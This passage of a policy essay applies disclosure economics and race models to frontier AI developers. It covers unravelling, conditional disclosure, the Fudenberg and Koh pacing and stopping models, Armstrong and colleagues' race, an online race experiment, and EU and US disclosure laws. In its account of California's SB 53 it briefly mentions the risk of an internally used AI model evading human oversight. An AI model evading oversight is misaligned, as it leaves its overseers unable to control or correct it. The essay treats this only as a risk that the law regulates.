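The conclusion depends on disclosure being cheap. In 1982 the economist Boyan Jovanovic analysed what happens when it is not. In the example above, suppose that disclosing costs a firm 0.1, perhaps because the evidence reveals trade secrets. A firm with quality 0.2 is left with 0.1 if it discloses. If all the firms below 0.2 stay silent, their average quality is also 0.1, so this firm gains nothing by disclosing, and those below it would lose. In general, the cut-off is twice the cost. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no firm discloses, so observers learn nothing about a firm's quality from its silence.

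Unravelling also assumes that a developer wants every audience to draw the same conclusion. A developer that has paused training may want its rivals to know, but may not want its investors to worry about the delay. It might stay silent to reassure investors, so rivals should be slower to conclude from its silence that it is still training.

### When a firm has no proof to show

In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye showed that unravelling also stops early if some firms have no evidence and outsiders cannot tell whether a silent firm is one of them or is hiding bad news.

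Let π be the chance that a firm has no proof, whatever its quality, and let *c* be the quality below which a firm with proof stays silent. Two kinds of firm are then silent. A fraction π of all firms have no proof, and their average quality is 0.5. Another fraction, (1 − π)*c*, have proof but hide it, and their average quality is *c*/2. A firm exactly at the cut-off must do equally well by disclosing and by staying silent, so *c* must equal the average quality of all the silent firms:

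*c* = [0.5π + (1 − π)*c* × *c*/2] / [π + (1 − π)*c*].

Solving this gives *c* = √π / (1 + √π).

| Chance that a firm has no proof | Firms with proof stay silent below | Silent firms that really have no proof |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 32% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% |

When half of all firms lack proof, a firm that says "we could not show it" is probably telling the truth. When only a tenth lack proof, about two in three firms that say this are hiding something. Better means of proof therefore make the excuse less believable, though they don't show which firms are lying. The effect is gradual, since even when 99% of firms have proof, those below 0.09 can still withhold it and pass as firms that have none.

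As proof becomes more common, customers increasingly undervalue the firms that truly have none. These firms' average quality is 0.5 throughout, but customers value them at 0.41 when half of all firms lack proof and at 0.24 when a tenth do. An AI developer could be in this position if it can show what happened in one data centre but cannot show that it has no others. A regulator that wants to treat silence as a bad sign should first make sure that careful developers have a workable way to prove their case.

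In Dye's model, firms lack proof through bad luck, but a firm can also choose not to look for evidence. Suppose a firm does not yet know its own quality, and a test would reveal it and supply proof. If a tenth of the other firms lack proof, the firm can expect customers to value it at 0.53 on average if it takes the test and 0.24 if it does not. Taking the test gives the higher value because the firm can hide a bad result. If the test is cheap and a firm still refuses it, outsiders should suspect that the firm already has a good idea of the result.

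### How people read silence

Unravelling also requires a sceptical audience. In an experiment published in 2021, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin gave one participant, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number to a partner or leave the report blank, but could not lie. The partner then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess.

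If every sender left the report blank, the average number would be 3, so those with a 4 or 5 should report it. The average of the remaining numbers is then 2, so those with a 3 should report it too. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 should also report it. A blank report should therefore always mean 1.

In practice, senders reported high numbers but often hid low ones. They could profit from this because many partners guessed too high when they saw a blank report. On average, the senders correctly anticipated these guesses. Partners became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the hidden numbers.

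Outsiders seldom get that kind of feedback about AI companies, because they may never learn what a silent developer was hiding. Even a small number of trusting people can protect the worst firms. In the example with free and universal proof, suppose one customer in four naively values every silent firm at 0.5. Firms below 0.2 can then stay silent without losing anything, even though the other customers are fully sceptical.

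A company may also be able to avoid suspicion by committing itself to silence in advance. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) studies senders who can bind themselves to a rule about what they will say. In theory, a binding promise to be truthful makes the sender more informative when the audience cannot verify the information, but when the audience can verify it, commitment lets the sender reveal less. For example, if a developer has bound itself never to publish its test results, rivals cannot infer from its silence that a result was bad. Participants in the experiment broadly followed these predictions, though some did not. Rivals should therefore be wary of a company that never comments on its training runs, since such a policy can hide bad results even if the company applies it consistently.

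### What AI developers leave out

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models and how they build and distribute them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, published in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition changed some of the criteria and added companies, including the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall does not measure exactly how much less the same companies disclosed.

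The companies were least open about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release. Silence about computing power matters most for coordination, because it leaves rivals and regulators without the usual measure of a training run's size. Brundage and colleagues had hoped to fill this gap, among others, five years earlier by having companies measure the computing power behind a single project in detail.

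If unravelling worked well in this industry, a company with a low score would lose customers or investors until it disclosed more. The index suggests this pressure is weak. The leading developers it covers scored in the middle, and its compilers think these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

A company with a low score may have nothing bad to hide. Computing power and training data are commercially sensitive, and Jovanovic's analysis predicts that even fairly good firms will stay silent when disclosure is expensive. The index measures how much a company discloses, so a company could score well by describing unsafe practices in full.

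### Disclosing only if the other side does

Sometimes a company would be willing to prove one fact if it could do so without revealing another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries are close to war over territory, and the first does not know whether the second has a strong army. If the second is strong, it could let inspectors in to prove it, and the two could then agree on a peaceful division. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could attack. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if the first thinks a strong army unlikely enough, they go to war. Unravelling fails here even though the evidence is reliable and everyone knows it exists.

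A developer that has paused could face the same problem. The records that prove its processors are idle might also reveal how it trains its models, and a rival could use that information to get ahead.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which each party reveals its information only if the other is bound to do its part. Each party chooses a binding set of instructions that can depend on the other's instructions. If the two sets match, each party reveals its private information and acts as the instructions require. If one party has chosen different instructions, the other reveals nothing to that party and takes whatever action leaves that party worst off. In the war example, the second country would admit inspectors only if the first had already bound itself not to attack the weak point.

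They prove that such instructions can support any achievable outcome in which each party expects to do at least as well as it would if the others punished it this way. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no party could do better without another doing worse. No party gains by departing from the agreement, because it would lose the information and face the punishment.

The parties need reliable evidence and must agree in advance on what each will do with the other's information. Their commitments must be binding, and each must be able to see the other's. The instructions must avoid a deadlock in which each side waits for the other to go first. In the simplest version, the instructions work only with one exact counterpart, so two parties with equally cooperative but differently worded instructions would fail to cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also offer a more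 flexible version for computer programs that can simulate one another. They describe the approach as an ideal for very capable AI systems, or for people with much better technology, and accept that current systems cannot do it.

Companies could get part of the benefit from an intermediary. Farrell and Rabin note that a mediator can collect information from each side and promise to pass on only part of it, depending on what the other side has said, which is hard to do in ordinary conversation. Suppose a developer loses 1 point by revealing secrets when it proves that it has paused. A joint pause that both have proved is then worth 8 to each, more than the 7 each gets if both continue. But if A reveals its evidence first and B refuses to do the same, both go on training and A gets only 6. A can avoid this risk if both deposit their evidence with an outside firm that will open either both sets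 or neither.

Once A has deposited its evidence with the outside firm, B also cannot refuse on the ground that it alone would be giving up secrets. B may still doubt that the firm would keep those secrets safe, but A could address that by letting B choose the firm.

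## How visibility changes a race between developers

In the assurance game, each developer decides once whether to pause. A real race goes on for years, and a developer that sees a rival speed up or slow down can respond. Its information may be months out of date, because developers build and use models internally before anyone outside can try them. In one economic model of a race, shortening that delay helps because it deters developers from secretly speeding up. But in another model by the same two economists, learning about a rival's actions sooner can tempt a developer to wait for the rival to stop first. An older model suggests that a race becomes more dangerous when developers learn how capable their rivals are.

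### Developing no faster than safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking AI companies would slow down without a government making them. Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past development. A safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A company can therefore always develop faster than the threshold rises, or match it by developing at speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

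A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time. At a constant hazard rate of 0.9, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is about 59%. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because a model already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

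A company's profit rises at rate α with its own development and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose that α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, that the hazard rate is 0.9 anywhere above the threshold, and that both companies start exactly on it, each earning profits at a rate of 1. If both pace forever, their profits grow at a rate of ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5, and each company's total discounted profit is

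1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40.

If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits in the same way as extra discounting. Each company's total is then

1/(3 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.345.

Both companies therefore prefer joint pacing to joint racing. Whether each can expect the other to pace depends on the hazard rate. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, with boundaries at hazard rates of (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, which are 0.5 and 1 in this example.

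- **Hazard below 0.5.** Racing together is more profitable than pacing together, even with the risk of disaster. Permanent joint pacing is not an equilibrium, because either company would do better by racing.
- **Hazard from 0.5 to 1.** Pacing and racing are both equilibria. Each company is willing to pace if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race whatever happens.
- **Hazard above 1.** Pacing is still an equilibrium, but a plan to race in every situation is not. A company with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival kept racing.

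In these results, the companies' plans depend only on their current capabilities and the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also let the hazard rise as a company gets further ahead of safety. They then compare the boundaries with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

The example falls in the middle region, where the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, as in the assurance game. Suppose company A is on the threshold and B is 0.1 units of capability behind. If A slows to the speed of safety, B catches up after 0.2 units of time. A's total profit is 0.370 if B then paces too, but only 0.340 if B keeps racing. Racing from the start would give A 0.345. A should therefore give up its lead only if it expects B to pace too.

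Companies can also pause too late. If both are already above the threshold, they remain exposed to the danger while they wait for safety to catch up. In the example, pausing together is better than racing together only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time. Faster safety research shortens the wait and lowers both boundaries. With *g* at 3/4 instead of 1/2, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a hazard of 0.9 is well inside the region where racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

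### When new models stay hidden until release

Two companies can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once it sees the other speed up. The threat deters cheating only if a company tempted to cheat expects its rival to notice soon enough.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time *L* before it deploys them. Suppose A secretly starts racing while B paces. After time *L*, A deploys a more advanced model than pacing would have allowed, and B starts racing too. But B's extra progress takes another *L* to reach its products. A's products pull ahead during that second interval, and B can never close the gap because neither company can develop faster than speed 1.

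The calculation starts when A's faster progress first reaches the market. At first, A's profits grow at 2 − ½ = 1.5, because A's deployed models are racing and B's are still pacing. A discounts them at 3.9 (3 for impatience and 0.9 for the hazard), which leaves a net rate of 2.4. After a further time *L*, B's models are racing too and the net rate is 2.9. A's total profit from cheating is therefore

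*V*(*L*) = (1 − *e*^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + *e*^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

With no delay, this is 0.345, the same as joint racing gives. It rises to 0.377 at a delay of 0.25, 0.395 at 0.5 and 0.410 at 1. Pacing gives 0.40. The two are equal when *e*^(−2.4*L*) = 0.232, or *L* ≈ 0.61. Joint pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time.

These units are arbitrary, so 0.61 cannot be converted into months without estimates of all the rates. At a hazard of 0.9, a disaster takes 1.11 units of time on average, and 0.61, the longest delay that permits pacing, is a little over half of that. By the end of that delay, a cheater has built a lead that raises its profits by about 36% compared with a race in which the two developers are level.

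The table repeats the calculation for other hazard rates.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None: pacing fails at every delay |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Fast disclosure matters most when the danger is moderate. If the danger is small, companies race even with full visibility. If it is great enough, a company would not want to move faster than is safe, even in secret. When the danger is moderate, companies that underestimate it need faster disclosure than companies that judge it accurately, because a company that thinks the danger is lower expects to gain more from cheating and keeping its lead hidden.

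Fudenberg and Koh prove that joint racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, however short. If B is going to race whatever A does, A would lose profits by slowing down without making the race safer, because the danger depends on whichever company is further ahead. Two companies that can monitor each other almost perfectly may therefore still race and get 0.345 each instead of 0.40. Besides monitoring, they need a reason to expect restraint from each other, such as a joint public commitment.

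Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through embedded evaluators. Their analysis probably understates the public's interest in such disclosure, because it counts an AI model as dangerous only after deployment. A hidden model could also do harm while a company is using it internally, or if someone stole it. These risks would make secret racing less attractive to the company, but would expose everyone else to a danger they could not see.

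Another simplification in the model is that companies care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the public's losses.

### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a different kind of restraint. Each of two companies develops at full speed until it stops, and it can never restart. A company that has stopped keeps earning profits from its existing technology, but its rival's progress erodes them. The danger comes only from development, so it ends once both have stopped.

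Suppose first that each company sees immediately when the other stops, and that it is common knowledge that both are rational. Fudenberg and Koh show that neither company will then develop beyond a certain ceiling. The ceiling is the point where a company would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at its current level. It would stop once the hazard rate reached the rate at which further development would raise its own profits. If development raises profits at a rate of 0.5, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, the ceiling comes after about 2.3 units of time.

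Neither company goes beyond the ceiling in any equilibrium. If A stops there, B sees it at once and has nothing to gain by continuing alone, so B stops too. A can therefore end the race by stopping, and prefers that to continuing. The same reasoning works with more than two companies, because each can count on the remaining ones to follow.

Delay weakens this argument because B no longer responds immediately when A stops. Fudenberg and Koh assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. The news is conclusive, but until it arrives, B cannot tell whether A has stopped. Meanwhile, B's progress erodes A's profits, and the danger continues.

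In one of their numerical examples, the hazard is 1, a company's own development raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's development lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. Both companies do best by stopping together immediately, which is worth 10 to each. Racing forever is worth only 1.18, but a company that stops without its rival ever finding out gets even less, 0.74.

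If news that one company has stopped takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach its rival, racing forever is an equilibrium. If the average is shorter, both companies eventually stop in every equilibrium. The limit is this long, even though a disaster takes only one unit of time on average, because stopping together is worth far more than racing. A company should therefore risk stopping first even if there is only a 6% chance that its rival hears of it before a disaster strikes.

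Each company would still prefer the other to stop first. With an average delay of 1, a company that stops when it hears that its rival has stopped can expect a payoff of 6.9 from then on, while one that stops first can expect 4.7. Economists call this a war of attrition, because both sides want the contest to end but neither wants to give way first. While they wait, both companies carry on past the ceiling. Faster news reduces the reward for waiting. With an average delay of 0.1, the two payoffs are 9.5 and 8.9. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news arrives fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

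### When a rival may never stop

So far, each company has been certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. They call this type "crazy", but it could also describe a company whose leaders do not believe in the danger. Below, "trust" means the probability a company assigns to its rival being rational, and so willing to stop in the right circumstances.

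With the same payoffs and an average delay of 2, there are three levels of trust.

- **Below about 8.7%,** both companies race forever in every equilibrium, and a disaster is certain in the end.
- **Between about 8.7% and 17.4%,** there is an equilibrium in which rational companies stop together at once and another in which nobody ever stops.
- **Above about 17.4%,** it pays to stop first rather than race forever. Two rational companies may still miss each other, but the chance that neither ever stops is limited. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, it is at most 4.4%.

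These levels are far below the 7/8 needed in the assurance game, because here a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race and a company that stops alone keeps part of its profits. In other cases too, companies can stop together at an agreed moment or one after the other, and faster news affects these two ways of stopping differently.

Suppose each company thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational. The table gives the expected value of four courses of action, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. "Stop together" and "wait for proof" assume that a rational rival stops at the agreed moment. "Stop first" assumes that a rational rival races until it hears that the company has stopped.

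| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

At a delay of 3.3, a company does best to stop at the agreed moment. If it kept developing until it had proof that its rival had stopped, a disaster would probably come first.

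At a delay of 1, waiting for proof is better than stopping on time. Both companies can work this out, so both wait and neither stops. Neither gains by stopping first, since that yields 1.07, compared with 1.18 from racing. The agreement that was possible with slow news is no longer possible, and racing forever is the only equilibrium.

At a delay of 0.5, news is fast enough for a company to stop first and hope its rival follows. Fudenberg and Koh find that the changes occur at average delays of about 2.3 and 0.56. Between those values, the companies would be better off with slower news.

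This setback occurs only at a particular level of trust, which with these payoffs means that each company puts the chance that the other is rational at roughly 7% to 12%. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the temptation to wait can prevent a joint stop. Below it, the companies could not sustain a joint stop with slow news anyway.

Fast news does not guarantee that companies will stop racing. At 8.3% trust and a delay of 0.5, there may still be up to a 90% chance that two rational companies never stop. If each saw the other's stop instantly, that limit would fall only to about 30%. If trust is below about 4.7%, both race forever however fast the news is, so verification that a company has stopped cannot help much if nobody expects it to stop.

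### Which kind of restraint is more realistic?

The two models lead to different recommendations about delay, partly because the delayed information differs. In the model with adjustable speeds, a company learns late that its rival has sped up, so earlier news reduces the gain from racing secretly. The delayed information in the model where stopping is final is that a rival has stopped, and a company that learns this sooner loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first.

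A company also risks less by slowing down first if the decision is reversible, because it can start racing again if its rival does not cooperate. The possibility of a renewed race also deters the rival from cheating, and the company would lose that protection if it stopped permanently.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining was reversible, so it resembles a change of speed more than a permanent exit. Fudenberg and Koh justify treating stopping as irreversible because rebuilding teams and infrastructure can cost too much for a company to return within the period that matters. That reasoning would fit an agreement to shut down frontier development, or a company that had sold its computing power and lost its researchers, but a pause of a few weeks costs far less.

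However, the model with adjustable speeds does not include a rival that might never hold back, so it does not establish that faster disclosure of temporary pauses always helps. If developers seriously doubted each other, one might still delay its pause until it had confirmed its rival's. Agreeing on a date in advance would not remove the temptation to wait, though keeping pauses short would weaken it.

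### When knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which information about rivals increases the danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum of μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

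The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* measures enmity between teams, and at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know.

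| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing has a one in two chance of winning. If it cuts safety slightly, it becomes a little more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. With these numbers, the extra danger cancels the benefit, so both teams choose full safety.

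A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A strong team is careful because it expects to win anyway. A weak team takes risks to catch up, so the race is most dangerous when both teams are weak.

When both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team's lead limits how safe it can be without being overtaken. Suppose it leads by 0.3. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2, and would prefer that small chance of a safe victory to certain defeat. The leader therefore lowers its own safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. It can be completely safe and still stay ahead only if its lead is at least 1.

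Public information can be safer than private information in this model. If enmity is only 0.25 and μ is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 73% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues find that disaster is least likely when no team knows any capability, including its own, but developers cannot easily avoid knowing their own capabilities, so the realistic choice is between keeping them private and publishing them.

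In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) question the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and the one with the lower score can win by luck. A number *m*, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a lead matters. A state whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1, and more than 99% of the time if *m* is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the case in which *m* is infinite.

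Emery-Xu and colleagues identify two opposing effects of publishing capabilities. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically to win. They find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. They give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, which went ahead amid uncertainty about German progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

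Whether a wide gap lowers the risk also depends on how hostile the competitors are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that the competitor that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, if hostility is only moderate or that competitor is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. Publishing evidence that a very hostile rival is far behind could therefore lead that rival to take more risks.

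Sharing the gains from winning can offset some of the danger. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend Armstrong and colleagues' race model by having every company promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner must donate half, and companies value a donated dollar at half of one they keep, the chance of disaster in the example above with public capabilities falls from 42% to 30%, because losing is less bad for them. Bova and colleagues also find that companies that have joined rarely want to withdraw once they learn each other's capabilities. These results assume that every company joins and that the winner keeps its promise, which may be hard to enforce against a company that has just become extremely powerful.

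### Position and conduct

The models disagree mainly because the companies in them can do different things with what they learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot promise to be careful as long as its rival is, or respond if its rival isn't. Information can only change how hard the team competes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with adjustable speeds, a company that sees its rival racing can race too, and the prospect of that response keeps both from racing.

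The models also differ in what developers learn about each other. In the races with public capabilities, a team learns how strong its rival is but not how carefully the rival is working. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint depends on knowing a rival's conduct, such as whether it has sped up or stopped. A developer that learns a close rival is strong has a reason to hurry, but proof that the rival is holding back can give it a reason to do the same.

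Position and conduct are hard to separate completely. When companies can adjust their speeds, they observe each other's deployed capabilities and infer speed from how those capabilities change. A single benchmark score mostly shows a developer's position, but a series of scores also shows how fast it is moving. A disclosure can still reveal more about one than the other. The statement "We have started no large training run since November" describes conduct and reveals little about position. A list of what an unreleased model can do reveals position, and could alarm a rival that had thought itself ahead.

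The effect of visibility also depends on how the prize is divided. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the developer with the highest score wins outright, so a tiny disadvantage can decide the outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, both companies earn profits throughout, and a small lead brings only a somewhat larger share. Publishing precise capabilities is riskier if developers believe that whoever first automates AI research will leave everyone else permanently behind, because their race is then closer to winner-takes-all. The case for openness is stronger if latecomers can catch up by copying.

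A regulator could require developers to disclose their conduct publicly but report their detailed capabilities only to the regulator. Developers would then know that their rivals had held back without learning exactly how close they were in capability. However, the regulator would need to know a company's capabilities to judge whether its conduct was safe, and companies would have to trust the regulator not to leak the details.

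### An experiment with two visible rivals

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as competing technology companies. In every round, each participant chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff.

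| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant chooses safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Participant chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average was nine rounds. The participant who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied participants split the prize. But anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to how often they had chosen unsafe development, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

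The large prize made even a small risk tempting to take. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, two participants who always chose safe development would get 59 points each. If one of them chose unsafe development once, that participant would face a 10% chance of a setback but would otherwise win outright, for an expected 99 points.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that participants would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

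The main findings come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The most consistent predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both participants had just chosen safe development, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). It also seems to have reversed for leaders who had just made an unsafe choice while their rival played safe. Previous choices predicted behaviour more reliably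 than position in the race did.

Participants may have been copying each other. Fernández Domingos and Han found that a simple model with copying strategies could reproduce the general pattern, but they warn that these associations do not establish what caused each choice, because earlier moves and race positions also resulted from the race up to that point.

The experiment does not test whether disclosure makes a race safer, because participants always saw their rival's previous move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk, and this information was never hidden or delayed for any group. If people copy what they see, visibility could spread careful or reckless behaviour, depending on how the race begins. Participants also could not make promises to each other, and each risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm careful developers as well as reckless ones.

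A direct test would vary what participants could see. One group could see the rival's moves immediately, another could see them two rounds late, and a third could see only the rival's position. Comparing groups that saw only the rival's moves with the group that saw only its position would show which kind of information leads people to take risks. Adding a disaster that harms both players would bring the game closer to Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which a company has a reason to care about its rival's safety as well as its own.

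## Disclosure laws and pledges

How soon developers learn about each other's conduct depends partly on what the law requires them to disclose. The European Union and some American states now have disclosure laws for the most capable AI models. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to protect the public from dangerous models, not to help developers coordinate, so a law can work as intended and still leave developers knowing very little about each other.

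### What each regime requires

The table compares three of these laws with a federal reporting duty that ended in 2025 and a voluntary accord that six American companies signed in September 2026.

| | Trigger | What the developer discloses | To whom, and when | Who checks | Do rivals see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | That the model has crossed the threshold or will do so | European Commission, within two weeks | The Commission, which can demand documents | Only the model's entry on a public list |
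| **California SB 53: public report** | Releasing a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of risk assessments | Everyone, by the time of release | The attorney general can sue | Yes, with redactions |
| **California SB 53: internal use** | Assessing the risk of using such models internally | A summary of the assessment | State emergency office, normally every three months | No routine check | No |
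| **New York RAISE Act** (from 1 January 2027) | Being a large frontier developer; a safety incident | Safety framework; incident report | Framework to everyone; incidents to the state within 72 hours | A new state office | The framework |
| **Executive Order 14110** (2023 to 2025) | Training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Training plans, security measures, test results | Federal government, continuously | Department of Commerce | No |
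| **White House Accord** (voluntary) | Signing it | Findings of internal and external checks | A committee of the company's own board | An auditor the company hires | Not under the accord |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. A cluster that performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about six days and 10²⁶ after about 58. Developers have to reserve processors well before a large run, so they usually know in advance that they will cross the threshold, and the notification can be due long before training ends.

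The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A rival that sees a new entry learns that a large model exists, but the Act does not require the entry to show when training began or whether the developer has another training run under way.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade human oversight. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

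New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent third-party audits.

These state laws face opposition in Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order meant to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with varying state laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers must still comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

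Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about "ongoing or planned" training of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and about large computing clusters and their locations. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule under which companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

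### Telling a regulator and telling rivals

A confidential filing informs a regulator but not the developer's rivals. Suppose developers A and B have both paused and told only the regulator. In the assurance game, each should resume training unless it is confident enough that the other has stopped. Their joint pause can therefore collapse even though the regulator has all the information needed to save it.

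The regulator could prevent this by publishing one sentence: "Both developers have paused." If A and B trust the regulator and can count on each other to read the statement, it becomes close to common knowledge that both have paused. Neither has to reveal how it trains its models.

Current laws make little provision for such a statement. California's emergency office will report on safety incidents from 2027, but only once a year and in anonymised, combined form. These reports may help legislators decide whether the law is working, but developers will not be able to use them to find out whether a particular rival is training this month.

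Unlike a confidential report, a public one reaches every rival, so the developer will leave out whatever it wants to keep from them. The regulator then learns less than it would from a confidential report. SB 53 therefore requires both a public report on each release and a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

Once a developer publishes a report, rivals can no longer say they did not know what it covers. If the report is prominent enough, they also cannot say they could not count on others knowing. They can still say they could not check it, because the developer is describing itself. Audits such as those in Illinois can help with that, but only if rivals can see the auditor's conclusions, so a confidential audit would reassure the regulator without helping rivals.

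Governments can also withhold information. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A group of organisations then asked the administration to publish the framework for these reviews, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needs it to write its own rules. Rival developers have a similar interest in seeing the framework, because if one announces that its model has passed a federal review, the others cannot judge what that means without knowing what the reviewers looked for.

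### Training, internal use and release

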